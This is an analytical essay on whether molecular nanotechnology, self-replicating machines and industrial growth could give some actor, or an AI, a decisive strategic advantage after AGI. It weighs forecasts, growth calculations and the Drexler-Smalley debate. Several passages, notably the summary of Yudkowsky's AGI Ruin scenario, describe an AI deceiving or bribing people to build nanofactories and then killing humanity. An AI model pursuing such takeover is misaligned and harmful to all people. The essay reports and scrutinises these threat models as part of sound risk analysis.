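# Exotic technologies as a source of power after AGI, and how far to assume they are feasible

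## The claim and its four premises

Some arguments about advanced AI depend on technologies that nobody has built. Proponents of these arguments expect AI systems to invent such technologies soon and give enormous power to whoever controls them, whether a government, a company, a small group of people or the AI itself. The usual example is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of complex objects by machines that place molecules or atoms at chosen positions. Here, "exotic technology" means any unbuilt technology that needs new science or engineering, not just more of what exists.

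Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, makes an unusually concrete version of the claim. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent things, including their own successors, far faster than people could. She thinks that "a year or two" into that process they will probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), in which JS Denain and Anson Ho give their own views rather than the research group's, opens with her forecast and splits it into two steps. The first is that once AI does all of AI research, AI systems get much better very quickly. The second is that enough of these systems can then build the sci-fi technologies within a couple of years. Denain and Ho find the first step quite plausible. They think nobody knows whether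 the second is right, because people have worked hard on how capable AI might become but hardly at all on how difficult particular technologies are to develop.

*the future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different estimate of roughly five years for superhuman AI to develop nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes. It reasons that people could surely build these things given another 500 years of progress, and that superhuman AI working 100 times as fast would need a hundredth of the time. That works only if everything research depends on, including experiments and toolmaking, speeds up a hundredfold. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, an interview recorded in October 2025, Cotra observed that people's views on AI risk track how much they expect AI to accelerate science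 and technology, and that experts' expectations of AI's impact differ by a factor of 1,000.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Cotra's forecast concerns AI that has gone well past the human level. According to Wiblin, who interviewed her, she thinks the gap between AI automating AI research and an uncontrollably powerful superintelligence could be a year or less.

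### How the claim developed

People feared nanotechnology before they linked it with AI. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. In a survey of threats to human survival, Bostrom (2009) drew on Drexler to warn that molecular nanotechnology might yield weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs or biological agents. He listed superintelligent machines next, as a separate danger.

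Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, had already connected the two in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asked how a mind running on a computer could come to act quickly on the physical world. He supposed that it would chain its abilities together, as a hacker combines several small vulnerabilities to take over a machine, until it had "rapid infrastructure", his term for a means of manipulating the world quickly and on a large scale. He argued that molecular nanotechnology would qualify because its elementary operations are fast and because atoms are a ready supply of precise parts, so the machinery could copy itself and grow exponentially. He imagined an AI acquiring it within a week. After that, events would move on the AI's timescale, and the AI would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. But he wrote "molecular nanotechnology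 (or other rapid infrastructure)", so even in 2008 he treated nanotechnology as only one possible form of rapid infrastructure.

The terms for the political half of the claim come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition. A superintelligence with such a lead could form a "singleton", a world order with only one effective decision-making agency at the top. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale traces the idea back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing still better machines. The post also traces it forward to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which brought the assumption into US policy circles. Aschenbrenner predicted that governments would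 race for AGI once they saw how much influence exclusive control of it would bring.

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the most dramatic version. In its scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins. They form a crude nanofactory, which builds microscopic solar-powered machines that multiply, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model". He uses nanotechnology because other people have analysed in some detail what it should be able to do, and he treats those analyses as the minimum that a powerful enough intelligence could achieve.

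By 2025 the argument depended even less on any particular machine. The extinction story that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ends with a superintelligence that boils the oceans for coolant and takes stars apart for fuel. In an online supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* (2025), they grant that the technologies they name are "all speculative, in a sense". They consider it "an easier call" that a superintelligence would run close to the physical limits, whatever it built. This claim is harder to attack than the one in the 2008 chapter, and harder to test, because proof that nanofactories cannot work would refute only an example and not the general claim.

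In March 2025, Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND made a related but milder claim to a US Senate subcommittee. Drawing on a paper that he and Joel Predd had published that February, he described five national security problems that AGI might bring. Mitre (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" first. His example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that one strike disables the enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace, which involves no new physics. Mitre's definition of AGI covers both human-level and superhuman systems, so his wonder weapon might arrive well before anything that Cotra or Yudkowsky has in mind. In a video that RAND released with the testimony, Mitre urged the government itself to look for "potential pathways to a wonder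 weapon".

### The argument in four steps

These authors differ about the machine, the date and the owner. The strong form of the claim, the one that ends with somebody in permanent control, has four premises:

1. Powerful technologies that nobody has yet built are possible.
2. Advanced AI could develop them soon.
3. The first holder would keep them exclusive for long enough to exploit the lead.
4. The technologies would turn into lasting power.

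Cotra's sentence about spacecraft and nanotechnology covers only what is possible and how fast it could happen. A reader can accept both points and still doubt that anyone would end up ruling others.

Exclusivity also depends on speed, but on a project's speed relative to its rivals. If every leading laboratory accelerates together, a technology that was once fifty years away may arrive in two, but they may all get it within the same few months. According to Pimpale, exclusivity depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. If this takes hours or weeks, the first project to start might have technologies that are otherwise decades or centuries away while its rivals have nothing comparable. If it takes months to years, which Pimpale expects from systems like today's large language models, several projects would advance at the same time and none would necessarily have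 a large lead.

How long the monopoly must last depends on what the holder can do with it. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined one AI achieving nanotechnology six hours before another, and thought this lead might be enough because the first AI could use its fast machinery to disable the other's research. In *AGI Ruin*, he expects five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He therefore assumes a short monopoly, and concludes that a well-meaning leader would have to use it for a "pivotal act", some drastic step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Such a short lead is enough only if the leader has a very fast weapon, so anyone who doubts the weapon should also doubt that six hours, or even two years, would be enough.

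Of the four premises, the last is the easiest to challenge from history. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to gain control of the Soviet Union, although some senior officers, as pimpale recounts, argued for a preventive war before the monopoly ended. Mitre draws a related lesson from the history of military innovation, that the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. A new weapon has to fit into existing forces and work outside the test range, and the victim may still be able to retaliate. Yudkowsky could reply that these are problems for human armies. A machine that copies itself from air and sunlight would need no procurement office or trained crews, so if it existed, past weapons would be a poor guide to it. The precedents therefore count heavily against the premise for a wonder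 weapon of the kind Mitre discusses, but much less for the rapid infrastructure Yudkowsky describes.

Lasting power is a demanding standard. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the advantage is relative to the rivals of the day, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. The premise about lasting power is unnecessary for an attacker content with one global catastrophe, who needs exclusivity only until the attack is over.

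### Possible, practical and in time

The word "feasible" causes a lot of confusion in this debate because people use it to mean three different things. A technology is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it. It is practically feasible if somebody could build it with attainable tools, materials and error rates. It has timely feasibility if somebody could build it soon enough to affect the outcome under discussion.

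Interstellar probes show how far physical possibility can be from practical feasibility. Denain and Ho describe machines that would travel to another star, use whatever matter they found there to copy themselves, and send the copies on to further stars at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked through the physics of a 1980s probe design and a procedure for dismantling planets, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. Even if they are right that physics allows this, calculating energies and speeds only partly establishes whether anyone can build a machine that turns raw rock into a working copy of itself, including its launch system.

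Even if a technology is practically feasible, whether it is feasible in time depends on the outcome at stake. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would need more than eight years to reach the nearest star, which is a little over four light-years away, and news of its arrival would take another four to come back. That is too late to affect a struggle over who controls the Earth two years after AI takes over its own research, but it might easily be soon enough to affect who eventually settles other galaxies.

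Supporters of the claim sometimes keep these senses separate. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, argue from living cells that remarkable molecular machines are possible, but they also write that physical possibility is "no proof that engineers will be able to do it". They address the time needed separately, with an estimate that machine superintelligences could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. Their case for "soon" therefore assumes that such a mind would think that fast and that waiting for experiments would not slow it down much, and living cells are not evidence for either assumption.

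### Three classes of technology

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated" together as destructive technologies. It is reasonable to worry about all of them, but believing that each is feasible requires quite different evidence.

A country with cheap robot labour might build drones by the hundred million, and AI might fly them far better than people can. Since drones already exist, the doubts are about factories, materials and the enemy's defences. A molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that would build a wide range of products by positioning molecules, exists only as a description, but the description is specific enough for a physicist or a chemist to check parts of it and say which ones look wrong. Nobody can check a technology that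 nobody has imagined, so the case for expecting one has to come from history. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that a scientist in 1850 would have had a very hard time guessing many of the inventions of the next hundred years.

People merge the three classes without noticing. In *For FAI*, a forum discussion of whether nanotechnology is a good example to lead with, one reader took Yudkowsky to mean only that AI would invent some powerful new technology or find a highly effective new use for an old one. The reader reasoned that there are a dozen such options, so the chance that at least one works is pretty high. A longer list does make it likelier that something on it works, but not that the technology that works can copy itself in a day or disable a rival's laboratory in an afternoon. Those abilities belong to one entry on the list, nanotechnology, so the likelihood that drones will work can't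 support a claim that depends on them.

Pimpale lists eight routes to a decisive strategic advantage. Six start from things that already exist in some form, including cyberweapons, drones, biological weapons and the manipulation of people. Only the other two, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns", are exotic. Pimpale also expects an early superintelligence to start with technologies people already know about, since these should be easier to reach. Anyone bent on domination, Pimpale expects, would take the first route that works rather than wait for a better one while rivals catch up. If so, the exotic routes matter mainly where the familiar ones fail.

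### Who holds it

The danger a technology poses depends on who uses it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI takeover, in which misaligned systems overpower humanity, from human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. Mitre adds that AGI might explain the steps towards a dangerous weapon to people with no special skill, but he warns that knowing how to build such a weapon is not the same as building it.

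A state can display a weapon and benefit from the threat alone, as nuclear powers do. A company or a group of plotters mostly cannot, because the state would intervene as soon as it learned of the weapon. Pimpale concludes that weapons that must stay secret tend to do more harm, since their owners gain nothing from them without using them. Actors also differ in how much time they have. A military junta might control a superintelligence for a few days and a rogue employee for a few hours, so neither could use a technology that takes a year to build.

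Pimpale includes "plausible political will" in the definition of a decisive strategic advantage, because an actor must be willing to use a technology as well as able to. Pimpale gives the example of a bioweapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might accept that outcome but a democratic government would not, so the weapon may give a decisive strategic advantage only to the terrorists.

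An AI acting for itself has the most to gain from exotic technology. A government that wants to dominate its rivals already has soldiers, power stations and factories, and better versions of ordinary weapons may be all it needs. An AI that turned against people would control none of these at first, and if it killed the people who run the power stations, it would soon lose its electricity. This is why Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, stresses capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". Self-copying machinery would let an AI do without human help. Without such machinery, the AI would have to keep people working for it, by deceit, payment or force, or wait until ordinary robots could take over their jobs.

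## How self-replicating machines would multiply their owner's power

Machinery that copies itself would free an AI from needing human help. It would also be valuable to a government or a company, because the number of machines could grow exponentially. A factory that makes one machine a year has made ten after ten years. If a machine makes one copy of itself a year, and every copy does the same, there are 1,024 after ten years. Ordinary industry can't sustain that growth, because new machines need people to run them and the number of workers can't grow as fast. AI that could run the machines, and robots that could build and repair them, would remove that limit.

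Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of such growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call "a rough research note". In the first stage, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year. In the last stage, nanotechnology takes over, and doubling takes days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar assume a huge supply of AI as good as the best human experts, but no smarter. They estimate the figures for the first two stages from measurements of today's economy, and the figure for nanotechnology from an extrapolation and a comparison with animals.

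### Where the numbers come from

The tenfold rise comes from multiplying three guesses. Constant advice from an AI that watches through a phone camera might double the average worker's output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the mean. Better planning might triple output again, because top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI might double the manual workforce. The product is twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten. The measurements behind these guesses are real, but tenfold looks like an optimistic case. Multiplying the gains assumes that they are independent, and top firms probably owe some of their lead to better workers and better equipment. Good advice also can't increase the physical capacity of equipment such as a blast furnace.

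One of Forethought's two estimates for robot factories compares American manufacturing output with the physical capital used to produce it. In 2022, American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints "bn" for both, evidently a mistake). If all that output were new capital of the same kind, the stock would double in about two years. The calculation leaves out wages and the year or more it takes to build a complex factory, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation and better management to outweigh both and so shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

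The other estimate starts from how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small charge for factories that already exist. For the number of robots to double every year, the factories would have to double too, and a factory whose cost is now spread over ten years would have to pay for itself in one. After allowing for this, and for savings on human labour in making the robots, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

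Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has since done a much more thorough calculation. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, he combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with figures for how much plant each industry holds and how fast it wears out. He then works out how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate. If labour were free and factories ran as they do now, the economy would double in 1.1 years. Including the cost of the robots and computers that replace human labour raises this to 1.2 years. Even if replacing human labour cost ten times as much, the doubling time would be only 2.1 years.

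The price of robots has little effect on how fast the economy can double. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work would pay for itself in six weeks, yet the economy would still need more than a year to double, because it would also have to reproduce its steelworks, machine shops and buildings. Wartime-style work shifts would shorten the doubling time, while construction delays, poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels would lengthen it, leaving it at about 1.2 years. If people also consume the share of output that a standard economic model recommends, it rises to 2.2 years.

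A doubling time of about a year is a reasonable estimate for full automation with existing technology, but it assumes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery now makes up 1.1 per cent of American output and would need to make up about 17 per cent. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. A commenter who shared a podcast interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since he takes full automation as given and calculates what would follow.

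The case for robots doubling in number in days or weeks is much weaker. Forethought first extrapolates from experience curves, which relate the cost of making something to how much of it people have already made. In the American economy, the cost halves after about three doublings of cumulative effort. Computer chips have needed only a fifth of a doubling, and some energy industries have needed as many as ten. If robots cost half as much to make, the same number of robots can make twice as many new ones in the same time, so the growth rate doubles.

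If cost and doubling time both halve after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many machines, and their number is doubling every six and a half weeks. If this trend continued, an infinite number of doublings would fit into the following nine months, so something has to stop it.

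Forethought assumes that the energy available limits how many robots there could be. If 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth ran humanoid robots that each used 100 watts, about as much as a person, there could be 100 trillion of them, roughly a billion times the number ever made. After that much growth, the doubling time would be a few days on the cautious experience curve, a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the fastest. The last result is absurd, which suggests that the other two, produced by the same method, are not very reliable either.

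The comparison with animals is easier to believe, but it is weaker evidence of how fast a machine economy could grow. In good conditions, rats double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Both have brains, so fairly complicated things can copy themselves that fast. But a rat only turns food into more rats, while a machine economy would also have to grow the grain, smelt metal and lay power lines. Forethought concedes that fruit flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy. One of the note's authors later withdrew its description of biological rates as an upper bound, after a reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest design. The true limit for machines could be faster or slower than these biological rates.

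Small machines should also be quicker than large ones because their parts have less far to travel. This gain in speed doesn't require placing single molecules. An engineer commenting on Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a self-copying machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, although ovens and electric motors would not speed up in the same way. Once there were enough small machines, they could build full-sized ones.

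### What a head start is worth

Suppose two rivals begin with the same number of machines and double them at the same constant rate, but one begins earlier. Call the lead L and the doubling time T. The leader has doubled its stock L/T times before the follower starts, and after that the ratio between them stays the same:

advantage = 2^(L/T)

In the simplest case, which Binder gives, production doubles every year, so a developer with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. The table shows how many times larger the leader's stock would be for some shorter leads.

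| Doubling time | One-month lead | Six-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.03 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 weeks | 1.7 | 20 | about 400 |
| 1 week | 20 | 67 million | 4.5 million billion |

While a country with half its rival's industry can still fortify itself and find allies, one with a four-hundredth could not keep up in any contest of ordinary weapons, though it might still have nuclear ones. A lead of a year or less would therefore be decisive only with doubling times of weeks, which have the least evidence behind them. At the robot-factory rate, a one-year lead doubles a country's factories, and a rival would cancel that advantage by starting with twice as many.

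The growth rate can change over time and differ between the two sides. On the accelerating schedule worked out above, a one-year lead gives an advantage of a factor of 2 early on and about 11 by the time the leader's machines double every six and a half weeks. Differences in saving also matter. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries that start out equal, one of which reinvests everything while the other consumes half its output. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. A government that can hold down consumption might gain ground this way. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

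The formula also assumes that neither rival runs into limits on growth, which would soon be false at high speed. A stock of 100,000 robots that doubled every week would reach Forethought's ceiling of 100 trillion in 30 weeks, so the largest number in the table, which needs a full year of weekly doubling, could never occur. If each side has its own land, sunlight and mines, the leader reaches the ceiling first and stops growing, and the follower reaches the same ceiling exactly L later. An advantage of 400 would then shrink to nothing, so the leader would have to use it before that happened. But if both sides draw on something that nobody owns, such as the open ocean or the asteroids, the leader may have taken most of it by the time the follower arrives, which would make its lead permanent.

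If the machines double every six weeks, a spy who shortens a head start from a year to 12 weeks reduces the leader's advantage from about 400-fold to fourfold. Stealing a machine is of limited use unless it happens early. A thief with one machine, facing a leader with a million, needs 20 doublings, or more than two years, to reach the size the leader had on the day of the theft.

Self-replicating machines are harder to stop if they copy themselves quickly. Saboteurs would have to destroy about 11 per cent of the stock every week to stop it growing if it doubled every six weeks, but only 1.3 per cent if it doubled once a year. If the machines need an imported part, an embargo might work better than bombs, because copying stops when an essential part runs out. Whether rivals would act in time is a political question.

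The owner will also want the machines to do work besides copying themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, note that real replicators would wear out or suffer damage, and that their owner might divert them to other work once there were enough. Machines that are making drones aren't making more machines, so a leader who fears an early attack has to give up some growth to arm, and the follower can force this choice just by posing a threat.

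### Energy, materials and delay

A power station takes time to generate the energy needed to build a second one. Today's solar panels need about a year. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that electricity would hold back a solar-powered version of the present economy more than any other industry would. He then designs a solar system purely for fast copying. Its panels are a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would roll out over the ground and replace after a year. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the system would need about ten days to generate as much energy as it took to build. When he includes the factories that make it and the time they take to build, it could double every 16 days at best. Other versions of the design have doubling times between about ten days and a month.

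This calculation covers only energy. Robots and computer chips need longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they might well be slower. His design excludes molecular manufacturing, but he considers whether it could double faster. Nanomachines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still need batteries and cables, so they would also take weeks to double. If they did all their work on the spot, he can't rule out doubling in several days. Energy therefore doesn't rule out the rates that Forethought expects from nanotechnology, but this doesn't show that anyone could build it.

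Materials would start to run short after a few doublings. Binder's panels would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, about five times the power the world uses now, and tin would run out at around 1,000. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and panels without caesium should be possible, but each workaround takes time or energy, which slows growth when the leader most wants speed.

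Delay becomes more important as everything else gets faster. In the simple model in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the growth rate g satisfies

g = A × e^(−gD)

where A is how much new capital each unit of capital makes in a year, and D is the delay before the new capital starts work. If A is 8 and there is no delay, the stock doubles every four and a half weeks. With a delay of six months, it takes 15 weeks. Making the machines twice as productive then brings it down only to 11 weeks. A six-week doubling time therefore requires factories that go up in weeks, however efficient the machines inside them are. Binder's own estimate for existing and historical production methods, after rearranging them for cheap robot labour, is four to eight months.

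### Runaway replication

People worried about self-copying machines escaping control before they worried about anyone using them to win a war. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", which became known as the "grey goo" problem. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first serious attempt to work out how fast this could happen.

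Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, assumed that a minimal machine of about 70 million atoms could copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them, the descendants of one such machine could use up the carbon in all living things in a little over two hours. But he estimated that machines drifting on the wind from a single site would take about a month to spread round the world, although an attacker could release them at many sites. The designs of the time also contained far more sulphur than living things or rocks do, and collecting enough could make copying up to 41 times slower.

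Heat was a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that making each kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules. Machines that worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. People would notice faster machines sooner, and the machines would also run hotter and make more mistakes. A molecular force sensor that gives a wrong reading 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature would do so 3 per cent of the time at about 230°C and 16 per cent at about 730°C.

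The heat limit depends on the assumption that the machines are wasteful. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might release a thousandth as much energy. By Freitas's figures, the last round of copying could then finish in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the Earth's water. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and he pointed out that plants, after eons of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. The limit also matters less if the machines are built for something other than consuming everything. An attacker could let them multiply covertly to a modest total and then switch them to destruction, and Freitas considers this harder to defend against.

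Freitas's most alarming calculation concerns airborne machines, the case closest to the solar-powered swarm in *AGI Ruin*. They would run on sunlight and consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Starting from one machine, and ignoring the time they would need to spread, they could block out the sun in two days. They would go from dimming it by 1 per cent to covering it in only three and a half hours. Freitas hoped that sensitive dust monitors would catch them earlier. As a defence, he proposed releasing a million loads of tiny machines carrying nets, which would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. He reasoned that these could catch up because the swarm would stop growing exponentially once its members shaded one another, though the sky would already be dark by then.

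Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he had examined early enough to mount a defence. For the airborne scenario, this is true only if someone has already built the monitors and the nets, with technology as good as the attacker's. But he made a good case that grey goo is very unlikely to happen by accident, because a machine that could eat any living thing would take long, deliberate effort to design.

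Drexler came to think that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators. He and Chris Phoenix argued this in *Safe exponential manufacturing*, a paper that the Foresight Institute announced in 2004 in *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*. A nanofactory could be a fixed machine that cannot feed on natural materials or mutate. They thought that people could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. They were more worried about weapons, which would be easier to make than grey goo and would attract more money.

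Their argument addresses the escape of replicators but doesn't remove the owner's advantage. A nanofactory bolted to a bench can still make the parts for another nanofactory whenever its owner orders one. As long as power and materials keep up, the owner's stock can double as quickly as a swarm would, so 2^(L/T) applies to both. The main difference for a rival is that a nanofactory needs supplies of electricity and purified chemicals, which somebody could cut off, whereas a swarm would run on air and sunlight.

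## Whether physics allows molecular machines

A nanofactory that could copy itself in hours would have to join molecules at chosen places, very quickly and with hardly any mistakes. Nobody has built one, so the case that physics allows it rests on calculations and on the example of living cells.

Drexler opens *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers, by observing that coal and diamonds, or sand and computer chips, differ in how their atoms are arranged. He proposed to control that arrangement by mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chemical bonds at a chosen site by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his MIT doctoral thesis, he analysed how far heat would shake a molecular part out of place, how much energy moving parts would waste, how often reactions would go wrong and how long the machines would last.

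### Calculating what nobody can build

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what a technology could do before anyone can build it. He describes it as a study of "the timeless implications of known physical law" in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013).

An exploratory engineer, unlike an ordinary one, can choose designs that nobody can make yet, but they have to be simple enough to trust without a test, with wide margins wherever the physics is uncertain. Drexler designed a computer out of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 rods were easier to analyse than electronics, not because they would make the best computer. According to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, he and Ralph Merkle estimated four years later that a less cautious design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation.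 If a crude design would work, it sets a lower bound on what later engineers could achieve.

The method's main product is the design for a factory in *Nanosystems*. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the factory would take in a solution of small organic molecules and make a one-kilogram object about 20 centimetres across in about an hour. It would have ten stages, each with larger machines than the one before. It would be fast because its parts travel short distances. A part a million times smaller, moving at the same speed, can repeat its movement a million times as often.

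Heat is the obvious threat to such a machine, because it keeps every molecule shaking. For a tool on a springy support, the typical distance it strays from its intended position is

σ = √(kT / s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the stiffness of the support. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms on a common diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so along any one direction the tool would end up nearer to the wrong atom less than once in a billion tries. A tool a tenth as stiff would do so about one time in twenty. The calculation shows that a stiff enough tool could find the right atom, but not how to make the tool.

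Exploratory engineering has had some striking successes. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The speed v that a rocket gains is

v = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at launch and m₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone. Escaping from the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4, so the rocket has to weigh about 13 times as much full as empty, which is difficult but possible. With an exhaust speed of 1, which is generous for gunpowder, it would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much. A rocket first reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky published. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early with his proposal that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals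 to nearly the whole world.

Epoch AI uses these two cases to defend exploratory engineering, but admits that it selected them and that the record might look far worse if all the failed attempts were known. Two successes don't give a success rate without a count of the failures. Some well-known proposals have still not been achieved. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books in the world would fit into a speck of dust at 100 atoms per bit. A two-terabyte memory card is much bigger than a speck of dust and holds less than a fiftieth as much data as those books.

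Tsiolkovsky also had an easier task than Drexler. Gunpowder rockets had flown for centuries, and chemists had liquefied hydrogen and oxygen, so he was proposing a better fuel for a machine that worked. Drexler's factory depends on reactions that nobody had carried out by machine when he proposed it.

Even if the calculations are correct, they give little indication of when molecular machines could be built. Hanson accepts that physics allows full nanotechnology, but points out that getting there could still take several more centuries of steady progress. In 2013 he guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. At a constant pace, his percentages give about 60 to 240 more years.

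### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, thought that Drexler's chemistry could never work. He spoke of "fat fingers and sticky fingers" in a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, and made the full argument in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001.

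A chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, not just the two it joins. Smalley argued that a machine placing one atom would therefore have to control its neighbours as well, and assumed that each would need its own mechanical finger. The reaction happens in a space about a nanometre across, and the fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not let go in the right spot. Smalley's article calls both problems fundamental and unavoidable.

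Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His assembler would position reactive molecules, not loose atoms. The atoms in a molecule are already held in place by their bonds to their neighbours. Freitas and Merkle added that many reactions have only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings up the other. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that moves an extremely sharp tip across a surface. If single atoms proved too awkward to handle, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary methods, and the machine could then assemble them.

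The sticky-fingers problem has a possible solution too. *Chemical & Engineering News* published the open letter and three more letters between the two men in *Nanotechnology*, a feature introduced by Baum (2003). One of Drexler's illustrations there shows how a tool might release a carbon atom. The tool holds the atom by a double bond. The atom's free side reacts with a strained double bond on the workpiece, which attaches the atom to the workpiece. The tool then turns 90 degrees, breaking half of its double bond to the atom, and pulls away, breaking the other half.

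These replies show that the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections don't prove molecular machines impossible in general. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in every living cell, join molecules in a programmed order without either kind of finger, so no physical law forbids this. Particular tools may still stick to the molecules they handle, depending on the reaction.

Smalley then changed his argument. Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes, so Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. He argued that enzymes work only in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water, and that they can't make steel, copper, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley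 wrote, chemists had been missing it for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, preventing most side reactions by keeping apart molecules that shouldn't react. He claimed that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would change the conditions or choose something else to make. To handle damage and errors, he would use spare parts and designs that tolerate failure, as ordinary factories do.

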